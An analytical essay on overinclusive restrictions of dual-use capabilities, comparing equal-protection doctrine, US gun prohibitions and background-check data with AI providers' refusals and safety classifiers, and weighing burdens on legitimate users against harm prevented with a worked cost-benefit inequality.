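# Overinclusive Restrictions on Dangerous Capabilities: Guns, Immigration and AI Models

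## What makes a restriction overinclusive?

A restriction is overinclusive when it covers people or uses that do not pose the danger it exists to prevent. The problem arises wherever a capability is useful to many people but dangerous in the hands of a few, and nobody can identify those few in advance. Governments have long faced it in gun and immigration law. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models now face it too, because a model that can find weaknesses in a computer system can help someone fix or exploit them.

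Suppose two people each give an AI model the code behind an online shop's login page and ask it to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. One is a security tester hired by the shop, and the other is a criminal who wants the customers' card numbers. The company that runs the model can't tell them apart by their requests, which are identical, or by asking what the program is for, because the criminal would give the same answer as the tester. It can refuse both to avoid helping the criminal, but then the tester loses time or even the contract, and the flaw remains. Security professionals call such a capability dual-use because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A flat refusal to write such programs is a category restriction, meaning that it limits access by class without judging the individual case.

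### Two classes that seldom match

The standard account of overinclusive and underinclusive rules is "The Equal Protection of the Laws", a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek. It examines the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. Tussman and tenBroek saw a paradox in that guarantee, because laws work by sorting people into groups and "the very idea of classification is that of inequality" (quoted in Farrell, 1987, *Equality, Classifications, and Irrelevant Characteristics*).

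Tussman and tenBroek compared two groups. Call T the people who have the trait that the law names, and M the people who pose the danger (the "mischief", in older legal language). If T and M contain exactly the same people, the law fits its purpose. If some people belong to T but not to M, the law is overinclusive, and each of those people is a false positive. If some belong to M but not to T, the law is underinclusive. A law can have both faults, and curing one often makes the other worse. A rule-maker who narrows T to spare harmless people will usually exempt some dangerous people too. Tussman and tenBroek thought overinclusiveness was the worse fault. An overinclusive law can reach "the innocent bystander, the hapless victim of circumstance or association", as Stein quotes them in *Generalizing Disability*.

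The removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942 was both overinclusive and underinclusive. The government said it aimed to prevent espionage and sabotage, so M was the set of people who would spy or sabotage, and T was everyone of Japanese ancestry in the area. When the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the majority conceded, in a passage Farrell reproduces, that the number of disloyal people was unknown and that most of the group were no doubt loyal. By the Court's own account, then, most of T lay outside M. T also left out any spies or saboteurs of other descent.

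Whether two people belong in the same class depends on what the law is for. In Farrell's example, a group of Russian speakers are alike to a school filling its language courses, but not to one filling its mathematics courses. A rule-maker can therefore eliminate overinclusiveness on paper by restating the rule's purpose. Farrell recounts that the Supreme Court of Virginia did this in 1955 when it upheld a ban on interracial marriage. The court accepted the preservation of "racial integrity" as the law's aim, which a classification by race fitted exactly. An AI company could do the same. Refusing all requests for exploit code is badly overinclusive if the aim is to prevent theft, but the company could make the rule fit perfectly by restating the aim as writing no exploit code. Comparing T with M is therefore only useful when the rule is judged against the harm that people actually fear.

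T and M differ because M is usually invisible. It consists of intentions, or of acts that nobody has yet committed. An official needs something to check, so the rule-maker picks a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for the dangerous one. Age is a common choice. CALI's *Nonracial Classifications and Equal Protection Part 2*, a chapter of an online casebook for law students, includes *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that retired uniformed state police officers at 50. The rule used age as a proxy for unfitness, but Robert Murgia, the officer who sued, had passed the force's physical examination four months before he had to leave.

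Proxies can also go wrong because they are measured badly. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu used acreage as a proxy for distress when it waived the farm loans of people who held up to five acres. This was a benefit and not a restriction, but the misfit works the same way. The Madras High Court objected that a farmer with land in several villages had to tell a bank only about the land in that bank's area, so a large farmer could pass as a small one. Farmers with more than five acres got nothing, however much they had lost. Chandrachud (2021), in *State of Tamil Nadu v. National South Indian River Interlinking Agriculturist Association*, reversed the High Court's decision for the Supreme Court of India, largely on evidence that acreage did roughly track distress, since small farmers as a group were poorer and more exposed to drought and flood.

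### Persons, tools and requests

A rule-maker also has to decide what sort of thing to classify, and that choice settles who the false positives are.

Some rules restrict people based on their history or status. United States federal law, for instance, forbids people with a felony conviction from possessing a gun. This wrongly catches people like a bookkeeper who forged cheques thirty years ago and has never hurt anyone. Nationality rules work the same way. If a company blocks citizens of a rival state from using its model because it fears that state's army, it also blocks a citizen of that state who is studying medicine abroad.

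A rule about tools applies regardless of who would use them. A ban on a type of rifle applies to target shooters as well as murderers, and a rule that keeps every AI model above some level of capability off the market applies to everyone who might have used one. This has the advantage that nobody has reason to feel singled out, but it also makes T as large as it can be. If bad actors (people who would use the capability to do serious harm) are rare among those who want it, nearly everyone the rule restricts is a false positive.

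A restriction can also forbid a use or a topic rather than a person or a tool. AI providers do this with safety classifiers, automated systems that flag a request or the model's answer when it appears to fall into a risky category. The provider can then block the exchange or pass it to a weaker model. A classifier that flags discussion of how viruses spread between hosts will wrongly catch vaccine researchers and students.

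A rule about requests can't distinguish the tester from the criminal, even though it looks like the closest fit available because the harm lies in the use. A break-in is a crime unless the shop agreed to it, and the text of the request doesn't establish whether it did. The wording of a request is therefore a proxy too. Providers can combine the approaches, for example by refusing exploit code to everyone except accounts that belong to known security firms. This shrinks T, and the false positives are then the testers who work alone.

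### Why rule-makers classify at all

Tussman and tenBroek objected to a classification only where the facts did not support it or where it rested on a trait that the law forbids using. They did not ask the state to avoid overinclusiveness by judging each person on the evidence, although Stein describes both as distinguished civil libertarians. Courts have followed them in treating overinclusiveness as a matter of degree. In American law, according to Farrell, an ordinary law needs only a rational relation to some permissible purpose, while a racial classification must be necessary to a compelling one. Chandrachud draws a similar line in Indian law between the "rational nexus" test, which allows a good deal of imprecision, and proportionality, which pushes the state towards narrower means.

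One reason for this tolerance is the cost of judging people individually. Without categories, a gatekeeper who cannot read intentions must gather evidence about every applicant. Stein reports legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that testing every eighty-year-old driver and every fifteen-year-old drinker would be prohibitively expensive. Individual testing is harder for an AI provider than for a licensing office, because the provider cannot interview its users, who expect an answer within seconds. Still, the claim that individual testing costs too much needs checking in each case. Massachusetts, for example, was already examining its older police officers every year when it forced Murgia to retire because of his age.

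Individual judgement also gives officials power they can abuse. An official with full discretion over permits can refuse them to people he dislikes, while a written category at least limits his discretion. Very narrow rules carry a related risk, which came up in a 1949 Supreme Court case about lorries. New York City banned advertising on vehicles but exempted owners who advertised their own goods. On its face the rule was underinclusive, since a poster for the owner's own goods can distract a driver as much as any other. The Court upheld the rule, and in the passage that CALI prints, it said the local authorities might well have found that owners' advertisements caused less of a traffic problem.

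Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but warned that officials who are allowed to choose a few targets escape the political retribution they would face if the rule applied to everyone. On that view, breadth is useful because a restriction that annoys more people will lead more of them to complain to someone who can change it. This safeguard is weak when the restricted class consists of foreign nationals or people with convictions, because many of them cannot vote.

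When a harm is irreversible, waiting for evidence about each person looks reckless and a crude rule looks prudent. A company that wrongly refuses a researcher can apologise and open the account the next week, but it cannot undo an epidemic. This is a serious argument, and a version of it also served the majority in *Korematsu*, who wrote that it had been impossible "to bring about an immediate segregation of the disloyal from the loyal". But an inability to sort people immediately supports a rule only until the authorities have had time to sort them. Wrongful exclusion can also do irreversible harm, as it did to the families who lost farms and shops in 1942.

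### Before access, after access, after the harm

How far T and M diverge depends a good deal on when someone has to decide who may have a capability. In screening before access, such as a gun buyer's background check or a visa interview, the gatekeeper must decide from what is known before the applicant uses the capability. All of that evidence concerns the applicant's past or status, so the gatekeeper relies mostly on proxies, which produce many false positives.

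Screening after access lets people in and removes those whose later conduct shows a danger. The evidence is better than in screening before access because it concerns what people do with their access. But someone has to monitor all users, including the harmless ones, and notice the danger before the damage is done. Someone who spends three weeks probing one bank's systems gives plenty of warning, but someone who needs only a single answer gives none. Suspicious conduct is also a proxy for danger, though usually a better one than a passport, so some harmless people will still be removed.

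Punishment comes later still. It is more precise than any category restriction, because a criminal court tries one person for one act and people who have done no harm lose nothing. But a conviction does not undo the injury, and the threat of one deters only people who expect to be caught and care if they are. It does little to deter a thief in a country that will not extradite him, and it does not deter an attacker who intends to die.

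For AI models, the available choices depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor, limit and end a person's use. The provider could let both the tester and the criminal use the model at first, then close the criminal's account once it learned that he was attacking shops that had never hired him. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model on their own machines. The developer then sees no requests and can't recall any copies. It can't screen people after they have access, and no rule about who may use the model can last, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. The developer has to make one decision about the tool before release, and that decision applies to every future user.

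### Harshness and poor enforcement

A rule's breadth is a matter of who falls under it, and its severity is a matter of what happens to them. People often call a rule too broad when they actually object to the penalty. In the wartime cases, American citizens of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast faced first a night-time curfew and then removal from their homes. *Civil Liberties and the Japanese American Cases* describes how Chief Justice Harlan Stone upheld the curfew as a mild device, legitimate in an emergency, and declined to say whether the same findings would support any other order. The share of loyal people among those citizens was the same under both orders, but each of them lost far more through removal. A law that hanged only proven pickpockets would be savage without being overinclusive. Scanning every passenger's bag at an airport is highly overinclusive, but few travellers mind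 it.

Poor enforcement is a fault in how officials apply a rule, whatever the rule's scope. Justice K. K. Mathew, in a 1974 Indian judgment that Chandrachud quotes, illustrated overinclusiveness with King Herod, who feared that one boy would grow up to overthrow him and so ordered the killing of every boy born on the same day. In the Gospel of Matthew, that boy survives because his parents have already taken him to Egypt. Herod's order was overinclusive and badly enforced, but it was not underinclusive, because it covered the boy whom the soldiers failed to reach.

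This confusion is easy to fall into with AI models because the user sees the same refusal whichever fault produced it. Programmers say "killing a child process" when they mean stopping a subordinate program. If a programmer asks how to do this and is refused, the request was misclassified, and better engineering can fix that. The security tester is refused for a different reason. The classifier correctly identified her request as one for exploit code, which the provider's rule forbids, so a more accurate classifier would block her more reliably.

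Lederman and Sichelman argue in *Enforcement as Substance in Tax Compliance* that imperfect enforcement changes what a written law amounts to, in ways that can be predictable and beneficial. They say that perfect enforcement of the tax code would not always be best for society, even if it cost nothing. In their view, an agency that cannot get a poor law rewritten can improve it by varying the chance of enforcement with the type of taxpayer and transaction. An AI provider could similarly forbid exploit code to everyone but seldom act against accounts with a long record of ordinary security work. Its rule would then be narrower in practice than the one it publishes, but the tester, who can read only the published rule, would not know that she could rely on the narrower one. Jackson's worry about officials who pick their targets would also apply to the provider's staff.

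## How can the burden on legitimate users be weighed against the harm prevented?

An overinclusive restriction can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. To judge this, a rule-maker has to compare what legitimate users lose with the harm bad actors would otherwise have done. The example below makes this comparison with invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000,000 people seek access to a capability and 100 of them are bad actors, a base rate (p) of 0.01%. A category restriction that blocks 80% of the bad actors (t) and 5% of the legitimate users (f) would block 80 bad actors and 49,995 legitimate users, or about 625 legitimate users for each bad actor. A total ban would block everyone, or 9,999 legitimate users for each bad actor.

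These ratios measure how overinclusive a rule is. They don't settle whether it is worth its cost, which depends on three more quantities. Some blocked bad actors will get the same capability elsewhere, so let s be the share who find no substitute. Let H be the expected harm from one bad actor with access. This is an average that includes the bad actors who fail: if 99 out of 100 achieve nothing and the last does $100 million of damage, H is $1 million. Finally, let B be the benefit that a legitimate user loses when the rule blocks her. The restriction pays when

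p · t · s · H > (1 − p) · f · B

The left side is the harm prevented per person seeking access, and the right side is the benefit lost.

If B is $1,000 and s is one half, the category restriction costs legitimate users about $50 million in total. It blocks 80 bad actors, but half of them find another route, so it stops only 40. The harm prevented therefore outweighs the burden only if H exceeds about $1.25 million.

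The same calculation for a total ban gives a break-even H of about $20 million. But that compares the ban with doing nothing, and the rule-maker could also choose the category. Going from the category to the ban stops ten more bad actors and costs legitimate users another $950 million, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds about $95 million. If H were $50 million, the ban would be better than doing nothing but worse than the category.

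Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, gave an early version of this reasoning for AI. They observed that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, and called this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They expressed it as two ratios multiplied together. The Value Ratio compares the harm from all misuses with the benefit from all uses, which in the symbols above is pH/(1 − p)B. The Targetedness Ratio compares how hard the restriction hits misuse with how hard it hits use, or ts/f. The restriction pays when the product is above 1, which is the same inequality rearranged. (One sentence in the paper has the Targetedness Ratio upside down, but the printed equation is right.)

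If H is $2 million in the invented example, the Value Ratio is 0.2 and the Targetedness Ratio is 8, so the product is 1.6. The capability does five times as much good as harm, but restricting it is still worthwhile because the restriction removes a share of the harm eight times as large as the share of the benefit it removes. Some capabilities do more harm than good, so their Value Ratio is above 1. Anderljung and Hazell's example is DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs. Blocking legitimate users of a tool like that loses so little benefit that the restriction hardly needs to be precise.

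### Which quantity matters most?

The quantities on the left side are multiplied together, so a tenfold rise in p, s or H has practically the same effect on whether the restriction is worthwhile. But some can plausibly change more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the invented example at a time while B stays at $1,000.

| Case | Bad actors blocked | Legitimate users blocked | Legitimate users per bad actor | H needed to break even |
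|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original category | 80 | 49,995 | 625 | $1.25 million |
| Ten times as many bad actors (p = 0.1%) | 800 | 49,950 | 62 | $125,000 |
| A tenth as many bad actors (p = 0.001%) | 8 | about 50,000 | 6,250 | $12.5 million |
| No substitutes (s = 1) | 80 | 49,995 | 625 | $625,000 |
| Nearly all find substitutes (s = 0.01) | 80 | 49,995 | 625 | $62.5 million |

The base rate strongly affects both of the last two columns. Substitution affects how much harm the rule prevents, but not how many people it blocks. Since s can't exceed 1, eliminating every substitute would only double the harm prevented in the original case. If s falls to zero, the restriction prevents no harm, however dangerous the bad actors are.

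A substitute is often worse than the original, so a blocked bad actor may still do harm, but less of it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. A restriction can prevent only the harm that comes from this advantage, and s times H is best read as that added harm.

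Anderljung and Hazell describe a case where restricting an AI model might have prevented little harm. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so withholding a similar tool would not have stopped anyone with their skills. A poisoner would still have to make the toxin, and Anderljung and Hazell thought controls on chemical synthesis probably mattered more than controls on the model.

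Legitimate users find substitutes too, which lowers B. A tester who is cut off from one AI model and switches to another loses only the difference between them. But substitution rarely helps both sides equally, because a criminal will use a stolen account or an illegal tool that a hospital's security team won't.

H matters most to whether a restriction is worthwhile, because it varies far more than the other terms and usually has the least evidence behind it. A petty fraud might cost a few hundred dollars, while an engineered epidemic could cost trillions. Yet H doesn't affect the number of legitimate users blocked for each bad actor, which depends on p, t and f. A restriction can therefore be well worth having even if it is extremely overinclusive.

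### Why an accurate test still catches mostly legitimate users

Suppose a much better test catches 99% of bad actors and wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate users. Applied to the same million people, it blocks 99 bad actors and 9,999 legitimate users, or 101 for each bad actor. Most of the people blocked are legitimate, despite the low error rate, because legitimate users outnumber bad actors by about ten thousand to one. To block only one legitimate user for each bad actor, the original category would have to wrongly block just one legitimate user in 12,500.

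Filters on AI models can also have high error rates. Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image generator prompts to produce many more false positives than true positives. Such a filter might refuse any mention of "breast stroke" and still miss a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

Police searches raise the same problem, and Bambauer (2015), in *Hassle*, proposed describing them with four rates. The base rate is the share of people committing the crime. The miss rate (1 − t in the symbols above) is the share of offenders the police fail to catch. The hit rate is the share of searches that find evidence, and the hassle rate (f) is the share of innocent people the police search. The hit rate also shows how many innocent people the police search for each offender they catch. If one search in three finds evidence, that number is two.

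Bambauer's examples show why a rule-maker needs both the hit rate and the hassle rate. Her first example assumes 403 murders in a year in Boston, a city of nearly 640,000 people. If the police used a profile with a hit rate of one in three and caught every murderer, they would wrongly search at most 806 people, a hassle rate of about 0.13%. Her second example assumes that a sound study finds illegal drugs in 60% of Harvard's dormitory rooms and that an officer asks to search all of them. The hit rate is nearly twice as high as in the Boston example, but the police would search about 2,400 students who have no drugs, out of 6,000.

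The invented category restriction does badly on both measures. Its hassle rate is 5%, and its hit rate is about 0.16%, or one block in 626. Bambauer uses a hit rate of one in three as a rough threshold for police searches. A refusal from an AI company is usually less intrusive than a police search, so the threshold should be lower, but a rule with a hit rate this far below one in three needs a large H to make up for it.

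Bambauer would let the police reduce hassle by choosing at random among suspects. *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing* (Slobogin, 2016) recounts a version in which the officer lists ten randomly chosen rooms and promises to search no others on the basis of the study. This could work against drug possession, where the police don't need to catch everyone, but it works badly when the aim is to prevent a rare disaster. If an AI company blocked a random tenth of the people in the invented category, it would spare about 45,000 legitimate users, but it would block 8 bad actors instead of 80, and it would still block 625 legitimate users for each bad actor.

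### The price of a more precise rule

A rule-maker can often improve t and f by drawing the category more carefully, for example through identity checks and the power to revoke access. But precision costs money, and economists who study law have asked how much of it is worth paying for. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) was an early study of this question. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) drew on it loosely to list what changes when a rule becomes more precise: how well people comply, how many cases the rule gets wrong, and the costs of writing and applying it.

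Diver's main example is the American rule that grounded commercial pilots at 60. He supposed that the regulator wanted a pilot to retire once the risk of an accident, multiplied by its consequences, exceeded the cost of finding and training a replacement. This is the inequality for a single person. He then compared three ways of writing the rule:

- A rule that nobody may fly after turning 60 is clear and cheap to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying.
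- A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to fit the aim exactly, but officials will disagree about what it means.
- A set of tables covering experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on might sort pilots accurately, but it would be hard to use.

Judging each case under a vague rule won't necessarily cure overinclusiveness. Diver pointed out that officials can misapply such a rule, making it over- or underinclusive in practice. A more exact rule may only replace their mistakes with mistakes in the rule itself.

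The inequality can show how much a more precise rule is worth. Suppose a better rule would cut f in the invented example from 5% to 1% and still catch 80% of bad actors. It would spare 39,996 legitimate users a loss of $1,000 each, so it is worth adopting if it adds less than about $40 million to the cost of running the restriction, or $40 for each person who seeks access. Kaplow (1997) concluded in *General Characteristics of Rules* that lawmakers should look for the best degree of precision, not simply the cheapest. He argued that precision is worth most when information costs little to obtain and people's actions differ widely in the harm they do. Uses of a powerful AI model differ widely in harm, since one user may be fixing a website and another attacking a hospital, but the information needed to tell them apart is often costly to obtain.

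Diver expected officials to prefer flexible or detailed rules where mistakes are very serious, as with executions, and to tend towards simple rules where they must handle very many cases. An AI company faces both pressures, because it handles an enormous number of requests and worries that a few of them could lead to great harm.

A complicated rule can also burden people it never blocks. Kaplow noted that when it costs too much to find out what the law allows, people who expect only a small benefit from a legal activity may give it up. A student who isn't sure whether a question about toxins will get her account closed may never ask it. She isn't counted in f, because the company has no record of refusing her.

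### When the harm is enormous

If H is large enough, even a very crude rule is worth having. Anderljung and Hazell give nuclear weapons as an example. Countries can't easily defend against them or rely safely on the threat of retaliation, so they try to stop others from getting them at all. Few people would want to loosen this policy just because most of the countries it restricts are peaceful.

A crude rule is also easier to defend when legitimate users lose little by it. AI developers can remove harmful material from a model's training data, so that no one gets the resulting capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), this seems to work better against complex harms, such as help developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Most users don't need help with weapons, so the average B is small. The report contrasts this with coding skill,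 which is highly valuable to legitimate users but also useful for cyberattacks. Removing that skill would make both sides of the inequality large.

H is often a guess. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks by multiplying the existing number of attacks by the fraction that AI adds, the chance that an added attack succeeds and the harm it does. For a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the total is about $55.9 billion. One input is a 20% success rate for one class of attack. Halving the fraction that AI adds for every class of attack would halve the total. The paper also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many attackers there are. The existing number would then be a poor starting point.

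Catastrophes are even harder to estimate. Suppose an advocate of a total ban claims that each bad actor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. That makes H $100 million, so the ban beats both doing nothing and the category restriction. If the chance were one in ten million, H would be $10 million and the ban would no longer come out ahead. Hardly any evidence could distinguish between these probabilities, so whoever picks the number in effect picks the policy. An advocate could justify almost any ban this way, even one on chemistry textbooks, by naming a big enough disaster.

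Opponents could inflate B in the same way by claiming that each legitimate user has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making a discovery worth $100 trillion, which adds $10,000 to B. The ban would then cost about $11 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm. The calculation is no longer useful when a second unsupported guess reverses its answer.

One reply is to put bounds on H, since its exact value often isn't needed. If credible estimates run from $5 million to $50 million, and restricting the invented category does more good than harm at both ends, the disagreement doesn't matter. Experience can also supply a bound. Suppose 100 bad actors have had a capability for five years and none has caused a disaster. That is 500 years of use by bad actors, and a standard statistical rule of thumb then puts the yearly chance of a disaster at no more than about 3 in 500 for each of them. This refutes the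 claim that disaster is likely, but it doesn't rule out a chance of one in a million. Such bounds work well for fraud but badly for epidemics.

A rule-maker could also require a standard of evidence before giving a possible catastrophe any weight. Advocates of restricting an AI model, for example, might have to show that novices get further towards a weapon with the model than with a search engine. But nobody can ethically test the final steps, and proof may come too late when a harm is irreversible. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for heavier burdens. Modest evidence could support a delay of a few weeks, while a permanent ban would need much more.

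An expiry date helps when neither bounds nor tests settle the matter. The restriction lapses unless someone renews it with better evidence, so legitimate users don't lose access indefinitely because of an early guess. Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because s tends to fall as other sources of the capability appear. But officials may renew a rule out of habit, and when a rule works, there is little evidence that it was needed. Expiry also suits reversible decisions better than irreversible ones. A developer that withholds an open-weight model can release it next year, but one that has released it can't take it back. This is a good argument for a temporary delay when H is very uncertain, but not for an indefinite one.

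A very large H is also a reason to spend more on targeting restrictions well, as Anderljung and Hazell argued. Someone who believes that $100 trillion is at stake should be willing to fund a proper application process for vaccine researchers.

### What the formula leaves out

The right side of the inequality multiplies the number of people by their average loss, so it treats 50,000 people who lose $1,000 each the same as 50 people who lose $1 million each. A large security firm might hardly notice a loss that would put a freelance tester out of business. Restrictions also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, such as a virologist who asks about viruses every working day. Bambauer suggested giving repeated searches extra weight, because studies have found that frustration and distrust rise steeply with the number of stops. Adding up losses also ignores any right a person may have not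 to bear them for the safety of others.

Blocking legitimate users can also harm people who never sought access. If a tester can't find the flaw in a shop's login page, thieves may steal the customers' card numbers. Suppose one in every hundred legitimate users blocked in the invented example protects other people, and blocking that user exposes those people to a total of $500,000 in losses. The average B then rises from $1,000 to $6,000, and the break-even H from $1.25 million to $7.5 million.

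*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) accepts that tight restrictions on AI cybersecurity tools would significantly reduce misuse, but warns of an "offensive overhang", in which defenders lack the latest tools while a few governments or companies race ahead. If one of those governments or companies then attacks, or a hostile state steals its model, the defenders will be less prepared. Organisations with little money or expertise may suffer most, because well-funded ones can still get AI-driven defences. Anderljung and Hazell mention a less direct loss, which is that society has fewer people able to examine what the most advanced models do if academics can't use them.

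Preventing misuse can also benefit the people it restricts. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in blocking it. Spam filters sometimes lose a genuine message, but without them email would hardly be worth using. Counting only the lost messages would greatly understate the filters' value.

Finally, the formula treats the number of bad actors as fixed, but a policy can deter some of them. Suppose a company blocks nobody but keeps records that would let the police trace a crime to an account. Both t and f are zero, so the inequality shows no benefit from the policy. But if the records deter 20 of the 100 bad actors, half of those find no substitute, and H is $1.25 million, the policy prevents $12.5 million of harm and no legitimate user loses access. The company still has to pay for the records, and users give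 up some privacy.

Bad actors who aren't deterred may adapt. A criminal who learns which words trigger a filter will rephrase his request, while an honest researcher who sees no reason to disguise hers will keep setting it off. Over time t falls and f stays the same, so the restriction becomes more overinclusive even if the rule doesn't change. Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best when its details are secret. But secrecy makes it harder for legitimate users to know what they may do, and some will stop asking.

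## What has gun control shown about restricting by category?

American gun law provides data on quantities that rule-makers usually have to guess. Background checks record whom the government refused, and arrest records show what refused and approved buyers were later arrested for. Using both, researchers have found good evidence that the law's categories predict violence, but much weaker evidence that refusing people by category prevents it.

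### How the law classifies

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, suggested in a 2009 article on the right to bear arms that courts sort gun laws by what they restrict: who may have a gun, which guns they may have, where they may carry them, how they must store them and when they may take them home. Of these, researchers and courts have most closely examined the restrictions on who may have a gun as proxies for danger.

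The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026), a briefing for Congress, counts nine categories of people whom federal law forbids to possess guns or ammunition. The list, in section 922(g) of the federal criminal code, covers:

- people with a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, which includes most felonies
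- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs, and addicts
- people with certain mental health rulings or commitments on record
- people in the country unlawfully, and most visitors on temporary visas
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- people who have renounced US citizenship
- people under certain domestic violence restraining orders
- people with a conviction for a domestic violence misdemeanour (a misdemeanour is a less serious crime than a felony).

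Some of these proxies are much more closely tied to danger than others. A judge who issues a restraining order has usually heard evidence that one person threatened another, while renouncing citizenship shows very little about whether someone is violent. The felony category depends on the longest sentence the law allows, not on the sentence the judge gave or whether anyone was hurt. It therefore covers a bookkeeper who forged cheques thirty years ago, even if she never went to prison, but it does not cover an executive convicted of price-fixing, because Congress exempted antitrust offences and similar business crimes.

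Other laws restrict weapons or purchases. Since 1986 federal law has barred civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns, and several states ban rifles they class as assault weapons. Some states also require buyers to get a permit first, usually by applying to the police or another agency and often by giving fingerprints.

### One purchase

Suppose the bookkeeper tries to buy a handgun from a licensed dealer. She shows identification and states on a federal form whether she belongs to any prohibited category. The dealer sends her details to the FBI, which runs the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or to a state agency that does the same job. The agency searches criminal records, warrants, protection orders and other files, then tells the dealer to go ahead, wait or refuse. If the dealer is told to wait and gets no decision within three business days, federal law generally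 allows the sale. If officials later find that the buyer was in a prohibited category, they have to get the gun back, which is harder than blocking the sale.

The bookkeeper's forgery conviction is on file, so the system refuses her. Nobody involved asks whether she has ever been violent.

According to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (2024), agencies ran background checks on over 237 million applications from 1999 to 2018 and refused nearly 3.5 million, or about 1.5%. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* reports that the federal system ran 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024. Not every check is for a sale, because some states also check people who apply for or already hold permits to carry a gun. SGB Media, a trade publication, reported 2.22 million checks in December 2025, or 1.59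 million without permit checks.

A refused buyer can appeal. If the system has confused the bookkeeper with a felon who has the same name, she should win, and better records could prevent such mistakes. If the conviction is hers, she will lose even if she is harmless. In that case the refusal applies the rule correctly, but the rule is overinclusive, so the number of successful appeals doesn't measure overinclusiveness.

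### How well do the categories predict violence?

Researchers have to follow the people in a category for years to find out how many are dangerous. *Prior Misdemeanor Convictions as a Risk Factor* (Wintemute, Drake and colleagues, 1998) followed 5,923 people under 50 who legally bought handguns in California in 1977, using state records to find new charges against them over the next 15 years. Of these buyers, 3,128 had at least one misdemeanour conviction, which did not bar them from buying, and 2,795 had no criminal record.

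| New charge within 15 years | Buyers with a misdemeanour conviction | Buyers with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Gun offence without violence | 13.2% | 2.0% |
| Any violent offence | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault | 15.4% | 2.5% |

After adjustment for age, sex, race and time since purchase, buyers with a misdemeanour conviction were 7.5 times as likely as those with no record to be charged with any new offence. Even men with a single conviction that involved neither guns nor violence were 4.8 times as likely to be charged with a violent offence. Men with two or more violent convictions were 15 times as likely as men with no record to be charged with murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault.

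These are strong predictions by the standards of social science, but three-quarters of the buyers with a misdemeanour conviction faced no violent charge in 15 years. Kagawa, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Prior Convictions for Driving Under the Influence*, found a similar pattern among 79,678 Californian handgun buyers. Over 13 years, 9% of those with drink-driving convictions were arrested for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault, more than four times the share among those with no record (2%). The other 91% of buyers with drink-driving convictions were false positives by this measure.

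The 1998 figures also allow a rough estimate of what a ban on buyers with misdemeanour convictions would have done. Wintemute and colleagues estimated that about 139,000 people under 50 bought handguns in California in 1977, of whom 13,750 had a misdemeanour conviction and 118,560 had no record. At the rates in the table, a ban would have refused about 10,300 people who did not later face a violent charge, three times the 3,400 who did. It would also have been underinclusive, because it would have missed about 5,200 buyers with clean records who later faced a violent charge. The ban would have caught about 40% of the buyers in the two groups who later faced such a charge.

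The true result would probably have been worse, because California had deleted the old, inactive records of many buyers, who were likely to be less dangerous than those whose records it kept. When the researchers adjusted for this, the relative risk of a violent charge among men fell from 6.1 to 2.1. At a relative risk of 2.1, a ban would have refused about ten harmless buyers for each dangerous one and stopped only about a fifth of the dangerous buyers.

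Limiting the ban to people with several violent convictions would have missed more of the dangerous buyers. Most of the 3,128 buyers had no violent conviction, but they still had several times the normal risk.

How long buyers go without a charge also matters. In the first year after purchase, 18.5% of the buyers with misdemeanour convictions faced a new charge, against 1.6% of those with no record, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. Among buyers who got through that year without a charge, about 39% and 8% faced one over the next fourteen years, a ratio of less than five to one. The researchers therefore learned a lot from a year without a charge that they could not learn from the conviction alone, but a lifetime ban applies regardless of such evidence.

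### Does refusing people prevent violence?

Everyone in the 1998 study got a gun, so the study can't show what refusal would have changed. A refused buyer might get a gun from a friend, or commit the same robbery with a knife. A category can therefore predict violence very well even if banning sales to people in it prevents none. To measure prevention, researchers have to compare people who were legally refused a gun with similar people who were allowed to buy one.

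*Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (Wright, Wintemute and Rivara, 1999) compared people refused a handgun because of a felony conviction with buyers who had a felony arrest but could still legally buy one. After adjustment for earlier weapon and violence charges, the buyers were 21% more likely to commit a later gun offence and 24% more likely to commit a violent one. If refusal caused the whole difference, it prevented about a fifth of the violent offending that the refused group would otherwise have committed.

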